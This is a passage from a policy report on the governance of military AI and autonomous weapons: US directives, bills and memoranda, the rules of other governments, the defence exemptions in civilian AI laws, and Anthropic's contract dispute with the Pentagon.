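All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must undergo rigorous hardware and software checks, and tests in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that appears only when the parts of a system interact. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon that uses AI when new data come in.

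Testing continues after a weapon's first operational trials. When developers change the software, testers must check that critical safety features still work. For example, an update that helps a drone recognise camouflaged vehicles might also make it slower to respond to an order to abort.

The directive requires the weapons to "minimize" failures, which its glossary defines as reducing the risk of unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission. That is reasonable, since any weapon that fires carries some risk. But the directive gives no figure for an acceptable error rate, and leaves an under secretary to oversee the setting of minimum standards.

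The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation does much of this work, setting testing standards and approving the test plans of major programmes. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The tests would remain compulsory, but fewer people might be available to check them.

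### Senior review

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials at each of two stages:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the project. They check that the design allows for human judgement, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
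2. Before the forces put the weapon into use, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official on the panel. The officials now need evidence instead of plans. They check the test results, the training and the completed legal review, and whether engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly enough.

Because the United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, the directive requires this legal review as a matter of policy, not treaty law.

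The directive also covers software updates and other modifications. An autonomous version of an existing weapon generally needs senior review even if the original did not. An approved weapon needs another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures become substantially different from those approved earlier. These rules are more specific than anything in the REAIM declarations. But Pentagon officials decide which differences are substantial, and early design work, exercises and experiments don't require senior approval.

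### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review, though they still need tests and legal reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons that the forces don't intend to use in an autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases or crewed vehicles and ships from sudden or massed attacks, by attacking objects such as incoming missiles;
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again by attacking objects;
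- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, for instance by jamming a drone's radio.

The exemptions for autonomous weapons do not cover attacks on people. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, but the United States would let its forces develop and use one if the senior officials approved it at both stages.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the officials who would otherwise conduct the review can request a waiver. The directive does not limit how long a waiver lasts. It also does not define urgent need, which could cover a new threat to American troops or most wars.

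Everyone who checks compliance with the directive works for the Pentagon. The directive does not require the Pentagon to publish which weapons it has approved, rejected or exempted, or how many waivers it has granted. It also does not specify penalties, though a commander who ignored it could presumably face discipline. In the fiscal 2024 NDAA, the yearly defence policy law, Congress required the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive.

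### The ethics principles of 2020

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and the directive applies them to weapons:

- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: personnel understand the technology, and its data sources and design documents are open to audit.
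- Reliable: each system has well-defined uses, and testing covers those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Several measures in the American Political Declaration of 2023 follow these principles almost word for word. The United States was therefore asking other countries to adopt what was already Pentagon policy, which helps explain why the declaration did not visibly change American practice.

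The principles apply to AI generally, so they cover decision-support software, which the directive does not. But they are short and leave many questions unanswered. Like the declaration, they don't require forces to record which strikes a program influenced. The al-Rawi case in Iraq exposed this gap.

### The barred uses of 2024

The framework issued with President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 barred national security agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. It also required agencies to keep humans involved in actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons.

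One of the prohibitions stopped forces from relying on AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had rigorously tested the system and trained staff oversaw the estimates. It was one of the few American rules written for decision-support systems, and it was apparently still in force when the war on Iran began.

Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 of 5 June 2026 "rescinds and replaces" the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance". The replacement has fewer prohibitions. Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". These rules mostly repeat existing limits, since agencies were already barred from unlawful activities. The privacy protections refer only to American citizens. NSPM-11 contains no equivalent of the rule on casualty estimates.

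The memorandum ordered officials to write a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, with reporting requirements, so some of the lost limits could return. It also requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC nevertheless accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

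### The order to rewrite the directive

NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 and then review it every year, so that it keeps up with AI and respects the chain of command. The memorandum does not specify which rules to change, and its instruction to update the directive does not mention human judgement. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the memorandum could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. The changes could also be modest, since the memorandum calls for rigorous testing as well as faster adoption.

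On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that would require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Liang, the strategy also implied that the department would reassess its own earlier limits.

The new directive was due by 3 September 2026. By early December, no revised version appeared to be public, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can examine. Some of the new rules may stay secret in any case, because NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex.

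### A revised targeting doctrine

The Pentagon has also revised its doctrine on choosing targets, which guides how officers plan and carry out attacks. Bloomberg reported on the internal documents in June 2026, according to *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), on the Russian news site Life.ru. *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, reports that humans initiate actions under current rules. But the doctrine describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates actions under human control, because of the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress with AI.

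Both outlets were relaying another organisation's reporting in translation, so the exact wording is uncertain. If the account is right, the doctrine describes a possible change but does not yet authorise it. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs told reporters that the revision resulted from years of study.

The passage would not contradict Directive 3000.09, which already lets a weapon choose targets after a person has activated it. It is harder to reconcile with Admiral Brad Cooper's statement during the war on Iran that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. Human "control" could mean approving each strike or only supervising the system.

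### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Three efforts in 2026 aimed to bring together the armed forces' scattered drone programmes. In June, the Senate committee's defence bill proposed a new combatant command for autonomous systems, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The command would write doctrine, organise joint training and make the services' systems work together. Around the start of July, Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems who would report directly to the department's leadership, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). At the end of September, he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command.

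*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes guidance that Project Agincourt, an office led by Owen West, issued two months after Hegseth's proposal. The target is for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

A single command could make the rules easier to apply. Each service currently develops its own weapons and training, so one service may not learn of a fault that another discovers. The directive already makes combatant commanders responsible for using autonomous weapons only in ways that officials have approved, and the new commander would have the same duty if the organisation became a combatant command. But a commander whose job is to expand the use of these weapons may be reluctant to slow their adoption.

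### What the Senate committee wanted to make law

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) on 10 June 2026. The draft's AI provisions were the committee's first attempt to regulate these technologies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). They came mainly from two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted them into the basic text.

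The relevant parts of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) include section 1647, on policy for autonomous weapons, and section 1653, on human oversight of the use of force. According to Liang, the bill would require that:

- personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgement, and commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force";
- operators can supervise a system, receive enough data to monitor it, and intervene or end an attack;
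- fail-safe mechanisms allow people to take manual control;
- systems keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets;
- the Pentagon continues its senior reviews and tests systems against set criteria;
- the Pentagon keeps a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The committee did not define "appropriate levels of human judgment" directly, but this list makes the phrase more specific than the directive does. The supervision requirement might also change existing policy, because Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that nobody supervises after launch. The new standard could be hard to meet for a drone built to fight without a radio link, depending largely on whether a system must allow supervision at all times or only when communications work.

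Investigators could use the records to find out whether an old map, a mislabelled image or an officer's instruction had led to a strike. Three months after the Senate committee approved this requirement for American forces, the administration's diplomats at the UN talks said they would prefer to delete a passage calling for weapons to be traceable.

The repository would include mistakes that cause no harm. If a drone marked an ambulance as a target and the operator stopped it in time, there would be no casualties to investigate, but the entry could warn other units that use the same software. The bill would also require the Pentagon to study whether AI erodes essential military skills. A lack of those skills could worsen automation bias, because officers who have never checked a target without software may struggle to recognise the software's errors.

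The proposals may also cover decision-support systems. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*) that the Pentagon had used such systems to plan strikes in Iran and would now need "some kind of governance" for them. He said planners now ask software which targets to attack and which weapons to use, as well as how to attack them.

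The bill would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid.

### Rival bills and the limits on surveillance

The committee also proposed a ban on using these technologies to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, Bloomberg Law reported. Liang found this less specific than the protections in other Democratic senators' bills. The ban would not protect people abroad.

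Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, took a different approach in the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which he introduced on 4 June. The committee adopted large parts of the bill. According to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, he aimed to keep human authority over lethal force.

Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act, also before the U.S. Congress, defines autonomous weapons much more broadly than the Pentagon does. Its definition covers any weapon that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human intervention, whereas the Pentagon's covers only weapons that can both select and engage targets. Because of the "or", Schiff's definition could include a drone that finds a target by itself and then waits for a person to approve the attack. Another bill, S. 4656, stays close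 to the Pentagon's definition but would require notices about incidents.

The House's looser version required the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but left the details to the department. The House Armed Services Committee also included a section on reporting AI incidents.

| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee's bill | House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
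| Human judgement | Design must allow "appropriate levels" | Same phrase, with supervision and means to intervene | Pentagon to update its policy |
| Records of how a system chose targets | No specific duty | Required | Left largely to the Pentagon |
| Incidents | Monitoring of each system | Central repository, including near misses | A section on incident reporting |
| AI and nuclear launch | Not mentioned | AI may not decide | No bar comparable to the Senate's reported |
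| Surveillance | Outside its scope | Limits within the United States | No limits comparable to the Senate's reported |
| Who can change it | The Pentagon | Congress, by a new law | Congress, though the Pentagon would write the details |

Just Security wrote that these proposals form an emerging framework for protecting civilians but leave gaps, because autonomous weapons are only one of the military uses of AI that can harm civilians.

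### The final bill

On 14 July, a vote to begin debate on the committee's text in the full Senate failed by 50 to 46, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It needed 60 votes in favour. Negotiators therefore worked from the committee's version and the bill that the House had passed on 22 July. Calls for limits continued into the autumn, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong safeguards.

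The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, and the House posted that day's draft as the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The draft's early titles, on procurement and research, contain several sections on autonomy, covering standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, and a plan for reconnaissance units built around drones. Another section covers the leadership and annual reports of the office that oversees operational testing.

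These sections deal mainly with building and testing autonomous systems. It is not confirmed whether the committee's rules on human oversight, target records, incidents, nuclear launch and surveillance were kept elsewhere in the bill. Both chambers must pass the text and the president must sign it before any of it becomes law.

### The case for moving faster

The White House argues that rivals are deploying military AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties" while bureaucracy holds American forces back. It also complains that soldiers and intelligence officers cannot get models as advanced as those the public uses. NSPM-11 gave agencies 120 days to speed up procurement and bring in the best models from several suppliers.

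Delay can put forces at a disadvantage in a war of drones and countermeasures. If an enemy changed its camouflage every two weeks and American engineers had to put each retrained version of their recognition software through two rounds of senior review, the software would always be out of date. Officials could avoid this by approving a range of updates at the start, because the directive requires another review only when a change falls outside what they have approved.

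The argument is also weaker against the directive than against slow procurement in general. The exemptions already cover defence against sudden attacks, and the Pentagon can waive the review in an emergency. The Pentagon publishes no figures on how long reviews take, so outsiders cannot tell how much time weaker rules would save.

### The case for a statute

In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the American advocacy group ARI told the Senate and House Armed Services Committees that the Pentagon could rewrite its directive at any time without a vote in Congress. ARI also objected that the directive never defines human judgement, and asked for meaningful human oversight of every AI-enabled system involved in lethal force, which would include software used to produce target lists as well as autonomous weapons.

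The 2024 memorandum supports the first objection. One president barred a set of uses, and less than two years later the next president removed the whole list in one sentence. A statute would be harder to undo, since a president would need Congress to repeal it. Congress could still keep it up to date through the defence policy law it passes every year.

But a statute's effect depends on its wording and the resources behind it. If Congress copied the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", the Pentagon would still decide what it meant. The fiscal 2026 NDAA set up a steering committee on AI but gave it no dedicated staff or budget, and LawAI feared that the committee's senior members might pass the work to less powerful subordinates.

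Enforcement would also be difficult, because people harmed by an American strike abroad can rarely sue over it in American courts. Congress would have to rely mainly on hearings, audits and its control of the defence budget. To use these powers, it needs to know what went wrong, so the duties to store targeting records and report incidents matter at least as much as the wording on human judgement.

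## What rules have other governments set, and do civilian AI laws reach the military?

Outside the United States, Britain has the most detailed rules of those compared here. France and NATO have published principles, China and Russia have mostly stated diplomatic positions, and Israel and Ukraine have published no general directive on autonomy in weapons. None of these governments has a statute that specifically limits autonomous weapons. The civilian AI laws of the European Union, the Council of Europe and South Korea do not limit these weapons either, because all three exclude defence.

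### The United Kingdom

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. But a person can provide the required involvement before launch, by setting the weapon's operating limits. The ministry's example was defending a ship against hypersonic missiles, which may arrive faster than a person can react. Britain therefore permits some weapons that are autonomous under the UN experts' definition.

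It is hard to tell what Britain has given up, because the Ministry of Defence decides case by case what human involvement is appropriate. Computer Weekly reported that the campaign group Drone Wars UK called the ministry's claims "vague to the point of meaninglessness". Enemark told a parliamentary committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that Britain's strict definition of autonomous weapons seemed to cover only those controlled by highly sophisticated future AI. A government can promise not to build such weapons without cancelling any current project.

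The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive known as JSP 936, puts the policy into practice. Unlike the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, it covers decision-support software and image recognition for surveillance as well as weapons. It is based on "meaningful human control", the phrase many campaigners prefer, but the ministry takes this to mean context-appropriate human involvement, so a person need not approve each attack. Allies may not notice the phrase. The Cove, for example, gives the British standard as "appropriate human oversight".

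JSP 936 contains no list of banned systems. The ministry accepts that some ideas might be impossible to carry out responsibly, but thinks it much more likely that a team could find a way. Among other things, project teams must:

- define the conditions a system is designed for, and constrain its behaviour, for example by area, time or function;
- set performance targets and show that the system meets them, with more confidence where failure would be more dangerous;
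- identify everyone the system could affect, including the targets of military action, and assess the effects on them;
- name the people responsible at each stage of its life;
- halt its development or use if it is causing severe harm, until they can manage the risk.

Who approves a project depends on its ethical risk. Critical and severe risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Major risks go to bodies that oversee the whole of defence, such as its investment committee. For moderate and minor risks, the part of the ministry that runs the project can approve it or delegate the decision.

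These ratings are based on the risk that remains after safeguards. Suppose a team rates a drone's risk to civilians as severe, then lowers it to moderate after adding an abort button and a limit on the drone's search area. The decision then moves from the second permanent secretary to the team's own organisation, even though the lower rating depends on the safeguards working. The directive singles out AI used in physical attacks for "special attention", which should make a careless rating less likely.

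Nearly all the checks on the UK's military AI take place inside the Ministry of Defence. Each major organisation in the ministry must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI and send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. The ministry also published a progress report, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). An ethics panel with outside experts helped draft the ministry's AI principles, but it has no power to make decisions and, as of 2022, had played no part in policy on autonomous weapons.

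JSP 936 is an instruction to defence staff rather than a law. It distinguishes between what they "must" and "should" do, but a project that cannot meet a compulsory requirement may assess and manage the extra risk instead. In a cover note, the ministry described the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished.

Australia has also chosen a risk-based policy. Its Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) aims to keep individuals accountable for decisions that AI has informed.

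### Pressure to loosen the British policy

In February 2026, Luke Pollard, a UK defence minister, told Parliament that nobody could delegate responsibility for the use of force to a machine (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2026). In April he ruled out autonomous capabilities without context-appropriate human involvement (Parallel Parliament, *Armed Forces*, 2026). Five weeks later, ministers were re-examining whether humans should always choose the targets, and some officials wanted to let machines choose them in exceptional circumstances (Financial Times, *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*). One of those officials said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop" (Semafor, *Militaries mull the use of AI in war*, 2026).

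Ministers could let British forces give their weapons more autonomy without breaking Pollard's promise or changing the published wording. If a drone chose its own targets inside an area an officer had marked on a map, the ministry could describe marking the area as human involvement. The 2022 policy already allows for that.

In June 2026, the UK Ministry of Defence's leaders used *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) to urge all staff to adopt AI faster and to announce a taskforce whose projects include swarms of AI-enabled drones. They also promised, in one line at the end of a list of actions on staff and culture, to develop the ministry's legal and ethical framework for AI. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* gives the taskforce £100 million over four years and promises "clear policy frameworks" on dependable AI and its responsible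 use. JSP 936 was already due for review by November 2026, two years after its publication.

*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) called for mandatory testing and more transparency about how forces use AI. JSP 936 already requires much of this testing, so transparency would probably change more. If the ministry published how many projects had received exceptions, and at which level officials had approved them, Parliament could see whether the directive had ever stopped anything.

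Britain has not committed to binding international rules either. When an MP asked in October how the government was working with other countries to regulate military AI, the Foreign Office pointed to UN discussions, the REAIM summits and NATO, according to UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026). None of these has produced binding rules on military AI.

### France and NATO

France is clearer about which autonomous weapons it rejects, but the category is very narrow. In April 2021, the defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces minister, distinguished between fully and partly autonomous lethal weapons. It defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own rules of operation, including those for attacking targets, and can act without any assessment of the situation by military command. The committee advised France to renounce such weapons for legal, ethical and operational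 reasons.

A partly autonomous weapon can also identify, classify and attack targets, but only within limits of time, space and action that a commander has set. The committee considered these weapons acceptable if forces trained their users, controlled the risks and kept the weapons under command. A drone that picks out tanks inside a set area would be partly autonomous. It would become fully autonomous if it could decide during the mission to attack fuel trucks as well, or to search the next valley.

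The French line keeps the commander's orders in force, which any army would want, and makes clear who is responsible for the limits. But it permits most of the weapons that campaigners worry about, including drones that choose individual people as targets. The committee's opinion is also only advisory, so the minister could accept it without a vote in parliament, and a successor could abandon it in the same way.

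In October 2021, the NATO allies committed themselves to six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. The principles do not rule out any type of weapon. Most of them closely follow those the Pentagon had adopted the year before.

NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024 but kept its six principles. The revision paid more attention to disinformation and to generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. It also planned a network of AI testing facilities across the alliance. Shared tests could be useful even without a treaty, because an ally that joined a mission would know how its partners' software had performed.

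Each ally still approves its own weapons. NATO set up a review board for data and AI to help put the principles into practice, but the board cannot stop a member from deploying a system. The principles apply more directly to what NATO buys for itself. In 2025 it acquired a version of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, for its operational command. NATO has not published an assessment of whether that system meets the six principles.

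### China's definition of unacceptable weapons

In a December 2021 position paper, China called for military AI to remain under human control and urged large countries to be especially prudent. The paper is addressed to other governments. China has not published a directive for its own officers on who must approve an autonomous weapon, how to test it or when to switch it off.

In July 2022, China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An acceptable weapon could be highly autonomous but would stay under human control, comply with humanitarian law and allow people to suspend it at any time. An unacceptable weapon would have five features:

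1. It is lethal.
2. It carries out its whole task without human intervention or control.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

Critics consider this too narrow because a weapon appears to need all five features at once. An engineer could exclude a weapon by adding an off switch. A drone with fixed software would lack the fifth feature, even if it killed many people. The fourth feature describes conduct that humanitarian law already forbids. Few generals would want a weapon with the third and fifth features, since it might attack their own troops.

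China's proposal also leaves many weapons unclassified. For example, a drone that loses its radio link and keeps searching for tanks by itself fails China's test for an acceptable weapon, because nobody can suspend it. But it attacks only tanks and does not learn, so it lacks some of the features of an unacceptable weapon. China described its list of those features as not exhaustive, so more could be added, but that does not settle how to treat weapons that have only some of them.

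China had proposed defining lethal autonomous weapons by the same five features in 2018. That year Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese armed forces, described the country's position as "strategic ambiguity". By supporting a ban on weapons that hardly anyone would build, China could appear to favour restraint while its forces developed more practical ones. A treaty using this definition would still have some value, because it would forbid research into weapons designed to escape control, but it would not affect the drones armies are buying now.

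### Russia, Israel and Ukraine

In 2023 Russia told the UN experts about its defence ministry's approach to weapons that use AI. Russia accepts that people remain responsible for such weapons, but the approach is only a general concept. Russia has published no approval procedure comparable to the British or American ones.

At the UN, Russia has also defined lethal autonomous weapons as fully autonomous unmanned systems "other than ordnance". A drone that explodes on its target is arguably ordnance, so this definition might exclude many of the drones that have made autonomy a practical concern. According to Cole and Wilkinson, a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented deaths of this kind in Ukraine.

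Israel has internal rules on AI-assisted targeting but has not published them, so outsiders have to rely on the military's description. In April 2024 the military said its directives require analysts to examine each proposed target independently and check that it is lawful. That conflicts with what officers told +972 about the Lavender system. If the directives were public, investigators could establish whether those officers had followed them.

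Ukraine's government published a white paper in June 2024 on its plans to regulate civilian AI, which excluded the defence sector. Ukraine has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09 or JSP 936. Humanitarian law and ordinary military orders still apply, but no public rule specifies when a drone may choose its own target. The omission is understandable, because Ukraine is fighting off an invasion and manufacturers change their software as soon as Russia finds a new way to jam their drones.

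In August 2026, Ukraine gave Britain access to its Avengers AI Labs so that British developers can train military AI on battlefield data, Cole and Wilkinson report. Britain's JSP 936 requires teams to reassess how people control a system when its context changes, for example from Ukraine to another war. British rules would apply to the finished product, although no comparable public rules had governed the use of the weapons that supplied the data.

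| Government | What its policy rules out | Who approves a system | Form of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Weapons without "context-appropriate human involvement" | Officials or ministers, depending on the remaining risk | Ministry directive |
| France | Weapons that can change their own rules of operation | No detailed public procedure | Ministerial policy, based on the committee's advice |
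| NATO | No type of weapon | Each ally | Political commitment |
| China | Weapons with all five of its features | Not published | Diplomatic position |
| Russia | No type of weapon beyond existing law | Not published | Ministry concept and diplomatic position |
| Israel | Nothing published beyond existing law | Not published | Internal directives |
| Ukraine | Nothing published beyond existing law | No public procedure specific to autonomy | None published |

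Britain, France, China, Russia and Ukraine, unlike Israel, have joined Additional Protocol I, so they also have a treaty duty to review new weapons.

### How civilian AI laws exclude defence

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is among the strictest civilian AI laws. It bans some uses and imposes duties on others that it classes as high-risk. But under Article 2(3), it does not apply to systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exemption applies regardless of who carries out the work, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an army.

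The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, excluded only military systems. National governments later added defence and national security to the exclusion. This widened it considerably, because intelligence agencies and police forces can also claim to be protecting national security.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Its members and several other countries negotiated the text. Article 3 excludes national defence completely. A state may also choose not to apply the convention to national security, on the understanding that it still respects international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions.

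South Korea's AI Basic Act, which came into force in January 2026, exempts AI that is solely for national defence or national security and leaves the details to a presidential decree. South Korea has nonetheless been one of the main sponsors of the REAIM summits and the UN resolutions on military AI.

One legal reason for these exemptions is limited competence, or power to make law on a subject. Under the EU's founding treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, so the EU could not simply have written rules for its members' intelligence services. The Council of Europe's 1949 statute likewise excludes national defence from the organisation's work.

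Secrecy is another reason for exempting military AI. The AI Act requires companies to document high-risk systems, register many of them and open them to inspection by civilian authorities. An army that did this for its targeting software might reveal how to deceive the software. EU law already lets states withhold information if they believe disclosing it would harm their essential security interests.

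The AI Act also argues that international law is a more appropriate framework for lethal force. This makes sense for attacks in war, because a rule written for recruitment software or credit scores would be of little use to an officer who has to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. But humanitarian law has no regulator that inspects software, and it applies only to armed conflict. When an army uses AI to watch people in peacetime, the main limits are human rights law and each country's constitution.

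None of these reasons prevents a national parliament from regulating military AI. France or South Korea could pass a separate law, with secret inspections by cleared officials and reports to a parliamentary committee. The exemptions keep civilian regulators out, but they do not explain why legislators have set up no other oversight.

### A facial recognition system sold to an army and then used by police

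If a company sells facial recognition software to the army of an EU country, and the army uses it only to look for known fighters at a checkpoint abroad, the AI Act does not apply. The company does not need a civilian assessment of the product, and the army does not have to register it. Humanitarian law applies if there is an armed conflict, and human rights law may apply too.

The army then lends the software to the police, who want to find a burglar in recorded footage. The purpose is now law enforcement, so the exemption no longer applies. According to the Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, whoever uses a military system for another purpose must ensure that it complies with the Act. The police therefore become responsible for the software's compliance, although its developer may never have prepared the documents the Act requires.

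Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, the police will need approval from a judge or an independent authority within 48 hours of starting such a search, except for the initial identification of a suspect. Two qualified people will also have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless the law waives this requirement as disproportionate for police work. None of the published military rules compared here requires two people to confirm a name on a target list.

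Stricter rules, already in force, apply if the police connect the software to live street cameras. The Act forbids real-time identification in public places for law enforcement, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes, which do not include ordinary burglary. The police normally need prior authorisation even for a permitted search.

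Moving the software to a city also means it harms more people. Suppose it wrongly flags one innocent person in every 1,000. It would make one mistake every five days at a checkpoint that 200 people pass daily, but 50 mistakes a day on a shopping street with 50,000 daily passers-by. The error rate may also rise, because the army may have tested the software on men who stopped and faced the camera rather than on crowds walking past.

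The domestic intelligence service might ask the same police officers, using the same cameras and software, to identify people at a demonstration whom it considers a threat to national security. If the search has no other purpose, the Act's exemption applies again. Someone who was at the demonstration would struggle to find out which rules had applied to the search.

South Korea's law would produce a similar result at the second step. It classes the analysis of biometric data for criminal investigations as "high-impact" AI, and software that the police use to investigate burglaries is no longer solely for defence. But the law's main duties fall on companies that develop or supply AI, so it may do less to restrain the police. Britain has no general AI statute, so a British court would rely mainly on data protection, equality and human rights law.

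### Gaps for dual-use systems

The word "exclusively" means that a company selling software to both an army and a supermarket cannot claim the AI Act's military exemption for the sale to the supermarket. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must also follow the Act's rules for such models, because the models are on the civilian market. Those rules govern how a company builds and documents a model, but the Act does not cover what an army does with it.

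The limits of national security are harder to enforce than those of defence. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and other rights groups opposed a blanket exemption because a government could invoke it for ordinary surveillance. In 2020, in cases about phone and internet data, the EU's highest court ruled that a state could not escape EU law merely by citing national security. People can cite that ruling in court, but the AI Act contains an express exemption that is worded differently from the laws in those cases. They also have to know about a search before they can challenge it.

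Border surveillance falls under the Act in principle, and the Act classes many of its uses as high-risk, but with large concessions. Authorities register these systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see, and some of the EU's large migration and border databases have until the end of 2030 to comply. If a government treats an influx of migrants as a hostile act by a neighbouring state and sends soldiers to the border, it may claim that the soldiers' drones and cameras serve only defence.

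The Act also does not stop a European company from selling facial recognition to a foreign army for use abroad. EU export controls can require a licence for surveillance technology that a buyer may use for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. But each member state decides on its own licences, and once the software is delivered, the exporting government has little power to stop a foreign army from lending it to the police.

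## Can an AI company limit how a military uses its product?

An AI company can write limits into a military contract, but it often cannot tell whether the customer obeys them, and the customer can usually buy from a competitor. Anthropic faced both problems in 2026, after it refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon excluded the company under two laws meant to protect government computer systems from threats such as sabotage. A court in California found one exclusion unlawful, while an appeals court in Washington upheld the other.

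### What the contract allowed

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting the company a top secret clearance, and in July 2025 they signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

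Anthropic allows selected agencies to use its product for foreign intelligence analysis, and its terms with the Pentagon also permitted some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Those terms always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon did not treat either restriction as a security risk until the negotiations broke down.

Anthropic had different reasons for the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. The company also argued that existing law was not written to address the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully buy the location records of a million phones from a data broker. Analysts could not read them all, but a model could search them for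 everyone who had attended both a particular church and a particular protest.

### The demand for any lawful use

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording for three months.

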